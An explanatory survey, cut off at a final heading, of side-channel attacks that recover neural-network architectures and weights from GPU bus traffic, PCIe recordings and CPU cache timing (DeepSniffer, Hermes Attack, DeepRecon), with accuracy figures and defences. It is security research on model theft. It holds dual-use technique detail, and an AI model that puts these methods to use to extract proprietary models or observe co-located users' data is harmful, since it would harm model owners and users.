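# Information leakage from shared execution patterns in deep learning software and hardware

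## How a neural network runs and what a side channel is

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which performs a fixed kind of arithmetic. The network's architecture consists of its layers, their types and sizes, and the connections between them. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses in that arithmetic. Companies that sell access to a network, or ship one inside a camera or a car, often keep both secret. But running the network takes time, moves data through memory and uses power, and someone who measures these effects can sometimes work out what the owner has hidden. Security researchers call such an unintended source of information a side channel. Because most networks run on a few kinds of chip and a few software libraries, an attacker can often study the same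 effects in advance on their own equipment.

### One layer, from code to chip

The stack is everything between the description of a network and the chip that runs it: the framework, the libraries, the compiler, the driver and the hardware. A convolutional layer shows how they fit together. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image or the output of an earlier layer. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the corresponding weights and adds up the results. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue, and the inputs to later layers usually have many more. Suppose the layer has 64 filters of 3 × 3 and receives a batch of five inputs, each with 64 channels of 56 × 56 values. In PyTorch, a widely used framework, a programmer creates this layer in one line that states the channel counts and the filter size.

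AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* (2026) describes what happens when such a line runs. The Python call enters ATen, PyTorch's internal library for operations on arrays of numbers, and ATen calls the chip maker's library, which is cuDNN on NVIDIA's GPUs and MIOpen on AMD's. On a CPU, the call can end in Intel's MKL-DNN instead, as PyTorch's profiling tutorial shows. On a GPU, the chip maker's library then launches one or more kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU (in PyTorch's code, "kernel size" refers to the size of the filter instead). The CPU puts each launch in a queue and carries on without waiting, while the GPU works through the queue.

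PyTorch normally runs each operation as the Python program reaches it. It can also first collect the operations into a computation graph, which records each operation and where its inputs come from, and then compile the whole graph. Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* (2026) tries this on a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. Compilation combined the two into one library call, but the GPU still ran the same multiplication kernel, with a memory copy in place of the separate addition kernel. According to NVIDIA, newer versions of cuDNN also accept a graph and can fuse several operations. So the layers in the code need not correspond one to one with the kernels on the chip.

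How the library computes the convolution depends on the layer's dimensions. Most often it uses general matrix multiplication (GEMM), the routine that does most of a network's arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's *Convolutional Layers User's Guide*, for a batch of N inputs with C channels, and K filters of height R and width S that produce outputs of P × Q values, the convolution amounts to multiplying an (N·P·Q) × (C·R·S) matrix by a (C·R·S) × K matrix. If the example layer pads its input so that the output is again 56 × 56, the first matrix is 15,680 × 576 and the second is 576 × 64, which requires about 578 million multiplications.

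The architecture therefore determines the amount of work, and most attacks on architectures exploit this dependence. However, the amount of work does not always identify the architecture. A matrix width of 576 could mean 64 channels with 3 × 3 filters or 576 channels with 1 × 1 filters, and NVIDIA's measurements show roughly equal performance for convolutions whose equivalent matrices have the same dimensions.

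GEMM is only one way to compute a convolution. cuDNN can also apply a Fourier or Winograd transform to the data, do simpler arithmetic on the result and transform it back. It chooses an algorithm either by built-in rules of thumb or by timing all the candidates. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, counted seven implementations of convolution in the library at that time. A single convolutional layer could launch more than ten kernels, and a typical network between 65 and 1,500, so it is hard even to tell where one layer ends and the next begins.

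The driver, the software through which all work reaches the GPU, also affects which machine code runs. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains that a library file can contain machine code for several GPU generations, along with a more general intermediate form. The driver loads the machine code that fits the chip or, if none fits, compiles the intermediate form at run time. The same line of PyTorch can therefore run as different machine code on two GPUs, or on one GPU before and after a driver update if the driver does the compiling.

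### Processors and caches

A GPU consists of many small processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization* (Elafrou and Thomas Collignon, 2024) lists 108 of them on NVIDIA's A100 and 132 on the newer H200. A kernel starts many threads in blocks of equal size, and each block runs on a single multiprocessor. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes two levels of cache, the fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Each multiprocessor has its own small L1 cache, and all of them share a larger L2 cache (40 MB on the A100, 50 MB on the H200) between the multiprocessors and the GPU's main memory.

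Running time grows in steps because the work is divided into tiles. In one of NVIDIA's tests on an A100, a convolution that split into 216 tiles filled the 108 multiprocessors exactly, with two tiles on each. Slightly more input produced 220 tiles, and the last four ran alone in another round.

A CPU has fewer, more capable cores than a GPU. Each core has small private caches, and on most server chips the cores also share a larger last-level cache. Data moves from memory into a cache in fixed-size lines, typically 64 bytes, and a line's address determines which small group of slots, called a set, it can occupy. When a set is full, a new line pushes out an old one. Reading from the cache is many times faster than reading from main memory, so a program can time its own reads to tell which lines are in the cache, and from that whether another program has brought lines in or pushed them out.

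### The layer types

Convolution is one of seven layer types that recur in published attacks. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares layers by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic. On the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, arithmetic limits a layer's speed only when its arithmetic intensity exceeds a threshold between 40 and 139, depending on whether the data come from the cache or main memory. Below the threshold, memory access limits the layer's speed.

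| Layer | What it computes | Usual limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | weighted sums under a moving filter | arithmetic, if the matrices are large |
| Fully connected | each output as a weighted sum of all inputs | arithmetic for large batches, memory for single inputs |
| Normalisation | values rescaled by their mean and spread | memory |
| ReLU | negative values replaced by zero | memory |
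| Pooling | the maximum or average of each small neighbourhood | memory |
| Add | the element-by-element sum of two earlier outputs | memory |
| Attention | for each position in a sequence, a mixture of the other positions weighted by relevance | varies: matrix multiplications with a memory-limited step between them |

Changing the batch size can move a layer from one regime to the other. According to NVIDIA's guide, a fully connected layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 315 operations per byte for a batch of 512, but only 1 for a single input. Hu and colleagues found that the kernels for ReLU and batch normalisation look much alike from outside, as both layers write as much data as they read. Pooling can be distinguished from them because its output is smaller than its input.

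### A simple side channel

Every physical implementation of a computation emits unintended signals, including its running time, power draw, electromagnetic field and pattern of memory accesses (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*). A side-channel attacker looks for ways such a signal depends on the data or operations inside the computation.

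Timing is the clearest example of a side channel. ReLU turns many values into zeros, and multiplying by zero always gives zero, so some implementations skip those multiplications to save time. Suppose a layer has 1,000 multiplications that take one nanosecond each. If one photograph produces 700 zeros and another produces 400, the layer takes 300 nanoseconds for the first and 600 for the second. Someone who can time the layer can therefore tell which of the two photographs the network processed without seeing either. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), lists this optimisation among the sources of timing leakage. Performing every multiplication removes this particular leak but makes the network slower.

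Real measurements are noisier. Hugging Face timed one multiplication kernel repeatedly on the same GPU with the same data. Most runs took about 580 microseconds, but a few slow ones raised the average of five runs to 1,084. Hugging Face attributes the variation to changes in clock speed, heat, power management and background work by the driver. Attackers therefore seldom rely on a single number. They record a trace, which is a sequence of measurements from one run of the network. Both the order and the duration of events in the trace carry information.

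### What attackers want

Mohammadi and colleagues sort attacks by whether they target the architecture, the weights or the users' inputs. They call the weights "parameters", a term that also covers the biases a layer adds to its sums. Outputs belong with the inputs, since the text a language model writes for a user can be as private as the user's question.

The first two targets, the architecture and the weights, differ greatly in size and in how they leak. A handful of numbers describes the example layer's architecture, but the layer has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights. Layer sizes determine how long kernels run and how much memory they access. The values of the weights mostly don't affect either, because an ordinary GEMM executes the same instructions whatever numbers it multiplies. They do affect the circuits' electrical activity, so attempts to read weights usually rely on power or electromagnetic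 measurements. *Kraken* (2026) notes that such measurements can serve all three aims. Researchers have made them on microcontrollers, GPUs and FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

Owners have commercial reasons to keep their networks secret. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-4, an expense that a rival with a copy avoids. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) notes that a customer with a copy avoids the fees, and that an attacker who knows the architecture of a spam or virus filter can train a similar network and use it to test inputs designed to fool the original. Hu and colleagues add that many devices often carry the same network, so opening up one camera or car may expose all the rest. Weights can also retain traces of private training data. However, where a company has deployed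 a published architecture, an attacker learns only which one it chose, and where the weights are openly released, only the users' data is left to steal.

### Where the attacker stands

The surveys classify attackers differently. Mohammadi and colleagues separate physical from remote access. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, separate attacks that only query a network from side-channel attacks, which they divide into software observations, such as cache timing, and hardware measurements. *Cascade* (2026) puts a power probe and a cache-timing program in the same "hardware attacker" class, although the probe requires physical access to the device and the program may need only a rented account on the same machine. For execution patterns, it is more useful to distinguish four attacker positions by what each can observe.

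| Position | Typical case | What the attacker can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | the owner of a device, or someone close to it | power draw and electromagnetic emissions; with probes on the memory bus, the address, time and direction of each transfer |
| Unprivileged co-located program | another customer on the same cloud machine | the speed of its own memory reads and kernels while the victim uses the same caches and processors; any performance counters open to ordinary users |
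| Control of the host's operating system | a dishonest cloud operator, or an intruder with administrator rights | performance counters, scheduling, and which pages of memory the victim touches |
| Query access only | a customer of an online service | the outputs for inputs of their choice, and the time each reply takes |

An administrator can ordinarily copy a network straight out of memory and does not need a side channel. The third position matters when the victim runs inside an enclave, a region of memory that the hardware protects even from the operating system. The operating system cannot read the enclave's contents, but it still manages the machine. Similarly, encrypting the data does not stop the physical attacker in Hu and colleagues' study, who reads only the addresses on the bus.

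An attacker who controls the operating system can observe more than an unprivileged program on the same machine can, and an attacker who can only send queries observes the least. Zhao and colleagues observe that cache methods require a presence on the machine, while timing works in more settings but is noisy in distributed systems.

### Preparation and use

Because a trace is hard to interpret on its own, attackers commonly carry out a profiling attack, which has two stages. In the preparation stage, they run known networks on a system like the victim's, record the traces and label the part of each trace that came from each layer. This gives them a reference profile, which is either a collection of labelled traces or a classifier, a program trained to identify the layer from the measurements. In the second stage, they record a trace of the victim's network and use the profile to interpret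 it.

*When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) assumes that the attacker has a copy of the target device and knows which framework it runs. The attacker does not need to know the network's structure, because the attacker measures a function that the framework executes in the same way for any network.

Some attacks skip the first stage. To recover a weight, an attacker can predict how power draw should vary across inputs for each possible value of the weight, then keep the value whose prediction best fits the measurements. A profile is more useful for recovering an architecture, because the attacker has to recognise whole layers. Its usefulness then depends on transfer, meaning how well it works on networks and systems other than those used to build it. A victim's network may contain layers of sizes that the attacker never ran, and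 a different chip or library version may replace the kernels that the profile describes.

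## How an attacker learns to read GPU traces on their own machine

A reference profile helps only if a network leaves much the same trace on the attacker's machine as on the victim's. In 2019, Hu and colleagues gave a general reason to expect similar traces. Companies save work by building neural networks with standard hardware, drivers, libraries and frameworks. These components have their own rules for compiling an architecture into GPU operations and scheduling them. An attacker who buys the same GPU and installs the same software can learn the effects of these rules by running any number of known networks.

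In symbols, the argument is that

trace = g_E(architecture) + noise

where E is the stack and g_E is the function by which that stack turns an architecture into a sequence of measurements. The attacker has the victim's trace and wants the architecture, so they need the inverse of g_E. They don't have to understand cuDNN or the driver to get it, because a classifier trained on a copy of E can learn to go from trace to architecture.

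If the victim's stack differs from the attacker's copy, the classifier has learned to read traces from the wrong system. The 2019 text says that an attacker can learn the rules in the "same" execution environment, but the published version, *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), says "similar". Researchers have tested how similar the two systems must be by moving profiles between machines.

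Even with a perfect copy of the stack, an attacker can't distinguish architectures that produce the same trace. Dropout layers, for example, discard random values during training but do nothing once the network is in use, so a network leaves the same trace with or without them. This doesn't matter to the attacker, since both versions give the same answers. But two layers of different sizes can also look alike in a trace, and an attacker who picks the wrong size reconstructs a different network.

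Noise can also hide the differences between architectures. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this noise to variable input sizes, arithmetic that mixes number formats, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling. Some of these belong to g_E rather than to the noise. A compiler that always merges the same two layers changes g_E, and an attacker with the same compiler will see the merged version in training. But scheduling that varies from run to run is noise even for an attacker with an exact copy of the system.

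### Recovering the order of the layers

Hu and colleagues built the DeepSniffer attack on this argument. It recovers the types and order of the layers first, then the connections between them, and the sizes last. Earlier attacks on CPUs and dedicated accelerator chips had inferred the layer types from the sizes. Hu and colleagues thought this would not work on a GPU, where caches hide part of the memory traffic and cuDNN switches between several ways of computing a convolution.

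They found that the kernels for a convolution differed between networks, and even between runs of the same network, but the layers ran in a fixed order. In Inception, which has parallel branches, the GPU ran the branches one at a time. An attacker can therefore expect the sequence of layers to stay the same even when the kernels vary.

The attacker in the study has physical access to a device, such as the computer in a car. Electromagnetic emissions can reveal how long each kernel runs and how much data it reads from and writes to memory. An attacker who also taps the memory bus and the PCIe link, which connects the CPU to the GPU, learns the memory addresses too. From these measurements, DeepSniffer describes each kernel by a handful of features:

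- its running time;
- the volume of data it reads;
- the volume of data it writes;
- the ratio of its input to its output, taking the input to be whatever the previous kernel wrote;
- its dependency distance, meaning how many kernels back the attacker has to go to find the earliest one whose output it uses.

The last feature requires addresses. It is large for an Add layer that combines a recent output with a much older one.

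A classifier that used these features to identify one kernel at a time got about 30% of them wrong on average, and more than half in deep networks. But designers tend to arrange layers in familiar orders. A convolution is usually followed by normalisation, then ReLU and perhaps pooling, and a fully connected layer seldom comes directly after a convolution. Hu and colleagues compare the task to speech recognition, where a listener who misses a sound can often work it out from the rest of the sentence.

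They therefore adapted a speech recogniser. Its first part is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and retains information about earlier items. For each kernel, it outputs a probability for each of seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, Add and Concat (which joins several outputs end to end).

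A trace usually contains more kernels than layers, and nothing marks where one layer ends. The second part handles this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds a "blank" label to the seven types and labels every kernel. It then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks, so "convolution, convolution, blank, ReLU" becomes "convolution, ReLU". Several labellings can produce the same layer sequence, so CTC adds up their probabilities.

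Suppose a trace has only two kernels. For the first, the LSTM assigns probabilities of 0.6 to convolution, 0.1 to ReLU and 0.3 to blank. For the second, it assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Three labellings collapse to a single convolutional layer, with a total probability of 0.63: convolution twice (0.30), convolution then blank (0.18), and blank then convolution (0.15). Only one labelling gives a convolution followed by ReLU, and its probability is 0.12. The decoder therefore outputs one convolutional layer that launched two kernels.

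Training minimises the cost

cost(X) = −log P(L\* | X)

where X is the sequence of kernel features and L\* is the true layer sequence. If the true answer in the example is a single convolution, the cost is −log 0.63, or about 0.46. A real trace has far too many possible layer sequences to check them all, so the decoder uses beam search, which extends only the most probable partial sequences.

Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, using four fifths for training and the rest for validation. A program assembled each network from blocks such as convolution and ReLU, with or without normalisation or pooling, and joined some of the blocks by Add or Concat. It also randomised channel counts, filter sizes and strides, but kept the network's input and output sizes fixed. They trained the LSTM, which had a single hidden layer of 128 cells, for 100 epochs, which is a small job by current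 standards.

The experiments all ran on an NVIDIA K40 GPU with PyTorch, CUDA 8.0 and cuDNN. Under the study's threat model, the attacker does not know what software the victim uses, but the experiments trained and tested the classifier on the same stack. The results therefore apply to an attacker who has already identified the stack or guessed it correctly.

### How accurate the layer sequences were

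The study measures accuracy by the label error rate (LER). This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted layer sequence into the true one, divided by the length of the true sequence. An LER of 0.05 means five corrections per hundred layers. The 2019 and 2020 versions report somewhat different figures.

| Network | LER in the 2019 version | LER in the published version |
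|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | not reported | 0.020 |
| VGG16 | 0.020 | not reported |
| VGG19 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| ResNet34 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 | not reported |
| NASNet | 0.132 | 0.144 |

AlexNet and the VGG networks are simple chains of layers. The ResNets have shortcuts that skip some layers and rejoin the chain at an Add operation. NASNet, the hardest case, has many branches and was designed by an automated search. The published figures for AlexNet and VGG19 come from the version of the attack that doesn't use addresses.

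These well-known networks were used only for testing. The classifier was trained on random combinations of the same building blocks, so its results don't depend on having memorised VGG or ResNet. Hu and colleagues report that in its rare mistakes on ResNet34, it missed or wrongly added a normalisation or ReLU layer but identified the convolutional, fully connected and joining layers correctly.

Context accounts for much of this accuracy. On random networks, the LER of a classifier that labeled each kernel separately rose from 0.18 for simple chains to 0.5 for complex networks. With context, the LER rose only from 0.065 to 0.104. Relying on the usual block patterns could cause the classifier to make errors on a network that breaks them. The random training networks don't test that case because they follow those patterns.

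In the 2019 study, Hu and colleagues tested the effect of noise by adding random errors to the read and write volumes. The LER on the validation networks was 0.08 with errors of up to 5%, about the same as without any, and 0.16 with errors of up to 30%. They concluded that fake memory traffic would be a weak defence. However, the test changed only the measurements for each kernel and left the list of kernels intact. A real probe might miss a kernel, split one in two or pick up kernels from another program.

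### Finding the connections

A list of layers is enough to reconstruct a network that is a simple chain. For a network with branches, DeepSniffer uses the addresses on the memory bus to find which layers are connected. The weights and the input image don't change while the network runs, but layers write outputs that later layers read. A write to an address followed by a read from it therefore probably indicates a connection between two layers.

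For each layer *i*, DeepSniffer compares the addresses that *i* reads with those that each earlier layer *j* wrote. If any addresses overlap, DeepSniffer connects *j* to *i*. If no later layer appears to read a layer's output, DeepSniffer connects that layer to the next one in the sequence.

This works only if the data travel over the bus, because the attacker can't see what a layer reads from the cache. Hu and colleagues found that the layers where branches meet were the easiest to observe. By the time an Add layer needs the output of an earlier branch, other data have usually pushed it out of the cache. More than 98% of the reads by Add layers missed the cache, as did more than half of the reads by Concat layers. A partial address trace is enough, since a single shared address shows that two layers are connected.

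Applying the rule to every earlier layer could produce a false connection, because frameworks reuse memory and two unrelated layers may write to the same address at different times. An attacker can avoid this by considering only the most recent write to each address.

### Working out the sizes

DeepSniffer estimates layer sizes from the ReLU layers, which most blocks contain. On the K40, more than 98% of ReLU reads missed the cache, so the volume of data that crossed the bus was nearly the size of the layer's input. ReLU doesn't change the size of its data, so an attacker who knows a ReLU layer's size also knows the output size of the layer before it and the input size of the layer after it. For the two ends of the network, the 2019 version uses the PCIe transfers that copy the input image to the GPU and the result back.

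The total number of values doesn't determine a layer's dimensions. For a square input of height *IH*, filters of height *K*, padding *P* and stride *S* (the number of positions the filter moves at each step), the output height is

OH = ⌊(IH + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

and the number of output values is OH × OH × OC, where OC is the number of output channels.

Suppose the attacker knows that a convolutional layer takes an input of 56 × 56 × 64 values and produces 200,704 values. With 3 × 3 filters and a padding of 1, two different layers fit these sizes, because a stride of 1 with 64 output channels gives 56 × 56 × 64 values and a stride of 2 with 256 output channels gives 28 × 28 × 256, which is the same total. Running time doesn't help much to tell them apart, because both layers need 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 multiplications per output value, or about 116 million in all.

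The weights do distinguish the two layers. The layer with 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, which occupy 147,456 bytes at 32 bits each. The layer with 256 output channels has four times as many weights, which occupy 589,824 bytes. If the GPU fetches the input and the weights from memory exactly once, it reads 950,272 bytes for the first layer and 1,392,640 for the second.

Caching makes this difference harder to see. Some of the input may still be in the cache because the previous layer has just written it. If 55% of it is, the layer with 256 output channels also fetches about 950,000 bytes, the same amount as the other layer fetches with an empty cache. If some weights drop out of the cache too early, the GPU has to fetch them again, and the layer looks larger than it is. Addresses help identify the weights, which come from memory that no kernel has written to during the run. But according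 to the 2019 study, read-only traffic can also come from cuDNN's own working memory.

DeepSniffer doesn't resolve such cases. It assumes square data and a stride of 1, tries filter sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and picks at random among the combinations that fit. If taken literally, the stride assumption gives wrong dimensions even for common networks. For example, ResNet18 at one point goes from 56 × 56 × 64 values to 28 × 28 × 128 with a stride of 2. An attacker who assumes a stride of 1 and the usual padding would conclude that the second output is 56 × 56 × 32.

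The estimated totals were close. For ResNet18, DeepSniffer estimated 200,968 values for an output that had 200,704, and 25,280 for one that had 25,088. All the published estimates for this network are too high by either 192 or 264 values, whatever the size of the layer, so the errors are under about 1%. Even small errors matter when the attacker then splits the total into height, width and channels. Because 200,968 is eight times a prime number, no realistic square output has exactly that many values, and the attacker has to accept near matches. Estimates for fully connected layers were less accurate because their small inputs tend to stay in the cache.

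Newer chips probably make the size step harder. An output of 56 × 56 × 64 values at 32 bits takes up 0.8 MB, so the 40 MB L2 cache of an A100 could hold about fifty. When such a chip processes one image at a time, much of the data that DeepSniffer measured may never reach the memory bus. Compilers that merge ReLU into the preceding convolution also remove the kernel that the estimates depend on. Hu and colleagues suggested custom compilation as a defence. They also considered oblivious memory, which disguises the addresses, but thought it would use too much bandwidth for GPUs.

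### Using the architecture to fool the network

Hu and colleagues tested whether such an imperfect copy is useful by using it to make adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to misclassify them. As in the earlier spam filter example, the attacker develops these images on substitute networks and then tries them on the victim network. The attack tends to work better when the substitutes resemble the victim.

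Hu and colleagues attacked ResNet18. They used the harder, targeted kind of attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer the network must give. They took 100 images from each of ten classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and used four substitutes at a time.

| Substitute networks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixed: SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
| Four VGG networks | 18.1% |
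| Four DenseNet networks | 25.5% |
| Four other ResNets | 43% |
| Four versions of the extracted architecture | 75.9% |

The four extracted versions all had different dimensions from the real ResNet18, and the recovered layer sequence contained two small errors. These versions still worked far better than the other substitutes, so the attacker doesn't need an exact copy for this purpose. In a second test with a single pair of classes, four randomly chosen substitutes succeeded 17% of the time on average, and the best random choice reached 34%.

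The comparison probably overstates what the side channel contributes. The ResNet substitutes were ResNet34, 50, 101 and 152, so the experiment didn't test how well an attacker would do by guessing that the victim was ResNet18, a very common network. Side-channel information would be more valuable against a private architecture that nobody could guess, but the only victim tested had a public design. The gap between 43% and 75.9% still suggests that knowing a network's family is much less useful than knowing its layers and connections.

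In a later journal article, *A Systematic View of Model Leakage Risks in Deep Neural Network Systems* (2022), the group presents DeepSniffer as part of a general scheme for reasoning about which parts of a network are most sensitive to leakage.

### From emulated to recorded traffic

An obvious objection to these results is that Hu and colleagues took their measurements from nvprof, NVIDIA's own profiling tool, rather than from a tapped bus. nvprof runs on the victim's machine and reports the figures for each kernel. A physical probe delivers a stream of raw signals, and the attacker has to work out which belong to which kernel. The published paper says that the GPU's performance counters supplied the running times and the read and write volumes, but it doesn't say that they supplied the addresses needed to find the connections.

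Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, recorded real traffic by placing a commercial protocol analyser on the PCIe link between the CPU and three NVIDIA GPUs: the GT 730, the GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 2080 Ti. Their attacker is a customer who has bought or licensed a device containing a private neural network. The device's software may be well protected, but the traffic between the CPU and GPU was unencrypted on these machines.

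The recording for a single image contained roughly one to four million data packets, of which only 1 to 2% were useful. Replies also arrived out of order. Zhu and colleagues restored the order by matching each reply to the request with the same tag, since the requests appear in the right sequence. They then picked out the commands that move data to the GPU and those that launch a kernel.

Like DeepSniffer, the Hermes attack begins with preparation on the attacker's own machine. Zhu and colleagues ran known networks there, recorded the traffic, and used nvprof to label the kernels. They then built a database of which layer type each kernel belongs to and where the layer's settings appear in the kernel's launch command.

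The attacker can then read the victim's traffic largely by looking up its kernels in their own recordings. The machine code of each kernel crosses the link on its way to the GPU, and the launch command contains the address where the GPU stored it. Because most developers use NVIDIA's precompiled libraries, the same machine code appears in the attacker's recordings and in the victim's traffic. The attacker can therefore match it exactly, whereas DeepSniffer estimates the layer type from time and data volume.

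The launch commands also contain the addresses of each kernel's inputs and outputs, which show how the layers connect. Since the GPU reuses addresses in larger networks, Zhu and colleagues tracked when each piece of data was valid. Filter sizes and strides appear in the commands as plain numbers, so an attacker in the earlier example could read off whether the stride was 1 or 2.

The weights also cross the link unencrypted, but they are hard to find among the other transfers because the framework often copies them to a new place in GPU memory before use. Zhu and colleagues traced them back from the launch command to the copy, and from there to the original transfer. Commands for very large transfers don't include the transfer's length, but the attacker can calculate it from the layer's dimensions.

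The victim models were a small network for handwritten digits, VGG16 with about 15 million weights, and ResNet20, all running in Keras and TensorFlow. Each reconstruction needed one image and took 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies matched the originals' accuracy on all three GPUs: 98.25% for the digits network, 93.59% for VGG16 and 91.45% for ResNet20. The copies lacked the originals' dropout layers and represented every activation function as a separate layer.

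The Hermes attack addresses only part of the objection to DeepSniffer. It shows that an attacker can recover the correct sequence of kernels and their connections from real, disordered recordings, using a database built on another network's traffic. But Zhu and colleagues recorded traffic on the PCIe link and read its contents. DeepSniffer relies on data volumes from the bus between the GPU and its memory, where its attacker can't read the contents. Neither study tested whether a probe on that bus would measure volumes as cleanly as nvprof does. DeepSniffer is therefore needed only by an attacker who can't read PCIe traffic, and that attacker would have to rely on measurements that Hu and colleagues only emulated.

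The database also shows how closely the attacker has to match E. A convolution's settings sat at different positions in the launch command on each of the three GPUs. A new GPU generation brings new machine code, and changing the framework changes which kernels a layer uses. Zhu and colleagues expect the method to work on other platforms, but the attacker has to repeat the preparation for each one.

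### Newer systems and language models

When operators switch it on, encryption now closes the gap that the Hermes attack used. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts both the bulk copies over PCIe and the channel that carries kernel launches. This encryption slows each transfer and launch. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20% and write that most networks in use still run without this protection.

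They also explain that the traffic of large language models is easy to interpret because PyTorch and vLLM, an engine for serving language models, load the weights in layer order and place them in large continuous blocks of memory. In one example, the starting addresses of five successive layers were exactly the same distance apart. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, over 91% of the address ranges corresponded to continuous physical memory. Someone watching the weights load could infer the order of the layers and estimate their sizes from the addresses alone.

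Launch commands may have become less informative. Many production systems use CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of kernels once and then replays it as a whole. Jain and colleagues argue that this leaves no visible sequence of launches during normal operation. DeepSniffer would also lose the launch and completion messages that mark where each kernel begins and ends.

There is little direct evidence on current systems. Jain and colleagues reproduced the Hermes attack on a small image classifier, but they logged the transfers in software and generated the corresponding PCIe traffic from the log instead of capturing it with a hardware probe. Large models are also harder to capture. The analyser Zhu and colleagues used could store 4 GB in each direction, which was slightly too little even for a 500 MB version of VGG16 because of the accompanying traffic. A language model with 8 billion weights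 takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. But analysers with 64 GB of storage already existed in 2020, and Zhu and colleagues also suggested capturing a large network in several overlapping parts.

DeepSniffer's classifier would need new training data to work on language models, because its seven layer types don't include attention. But transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models, may leave traces that are easier to read. In initial experiments for *Energon* (2025), they produced a staircase-like pattern in side-channel measurements of GPUs that was far more distinctive than the patterns of convolutional networks.

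## Cache observations of shared CPU libraries

DeepSniffer and the Hermes attack require physical access to the victim's machine. When a network runs on a CPU, an ordinary program on the same machine can obtain similar information without a probe or special privileges, because it shares the processor's caches, and often library code, with the victim.

### Two ways to detect a function call

To run a function, the processor must first load its code into the cache. An attacker who can tell when a particular line of that code enters the cache therefore knows when the function runs.

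Flush+Reload requires memory that the attacker shares with the victim. When two programs load the same library, the operating system usually keeps one copy of its code in memory and lets both programs read it. The attacker removes one line of a library function's code from the caches, waits briefly, and times how long it takes to read that line. If the read is fast, the victim ran the function during the wait. If it is slow, the line had to come from main memory, so the victim probably didn't run the function.

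Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory. The attacker fills a cache set with their own data, waits, and reads the data again. If the victim has run a function whose code maps to the same set, that code has pushed out some of the attacker's data and the second read is slower. But any other code or data that maps to the set has the same effect, so Prime+Probe is noisier.

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, in *Cache Telepathy* (2020), used both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, taking a measurement every 2,000 processor cycles, or less than a microsecond at 3 GHz. A read of under 75 cycles indicated a call with Flush+Reload, while a read of over 500 cycles indicated one with Prime+Probe. They consider Prime+Probe more practical in the cloud, where most providers have switched off deduplication, a feature that merges identical pages of memory belonging to different programs. Flush+Reload also fails against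 an enclave, which doesn't share its memory with other programs.

Neither method shows what data a function received. What the attacker learns depends on which functions they watch.

### Layers from calls to the framework

In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) describe DeepRecon, an attack that watches functions in TensorFlow. It works because TensorFlow calls a particular function each time it reaches a convolution, another for each ReLU, and so on. The researchers found a line of code to watch for each of eight operations: convolution, fully connected layers, ReLU, two kinds of pooling, merging two branches, adding biases, and softmax (which turns the final outputs into probabilities). Another function runs once per query, so the attacker can use it to tell one run of the network from the next.

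The attacker first reads the framework's public source code. Interpreting the trace doesn't require a classifier, because each call corresponds to one operation and the calls appear in the order of the layers.

Hong and colleagues tested DeepRecon with Flush+Reload on a machine running TensorFlow 1.9. They watched calls to eight operations, of which VGG19 makes 62 and ResNet50 makes 173. The counts for each operation, averaged over ten separate queries, differed from the true counts by a total of 1.1 for VGG19 and 2.3 for ResNet50. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, and elsewhere the study reports somewhat higher figures of 2.6 and 3.1 errors.

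The errors followed no pattern across runs, so the attacker couldn't learn to filter them out. Hong and colleagues suggest that another program may push the line out of the cache before the attacker reads it, or that the victim may call the function at the moment of the read. As with DeepSniffer, knowledge of common designs helped make up for the errors. ResNet50 consists of blocks with either three or four convolutions, so the attacker could recognise the blocks although some calls were missing.

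The counts alone can identify a published network. Hong and colleagues recorded 50 runs of each of 13 networks and trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to identify the network from its eight counts. The trees were correct 90% of the time on average, and 99% of the time when identifying only the network's family. Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker could train such a classifier on a different machine, because the number of calls doesn't depend on the hardware. This is plausible, but they describe only one test machine. They also expect the attack to work when a GPU does the arithmetic, because the functions they monitor belong to the part of TensorFlow that doesn't depend on the hardware.

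DeepRecon doesn't reveal layer sizes, because a convolution with 64 filters calls the same function as one with 512. It doesn't reveal the weights or inputs either. Hong and colleagues varied both and confirmed that TensorFlow's matrix multiplications ran the same code each time.

### Layer sizes from a matrix multiplication

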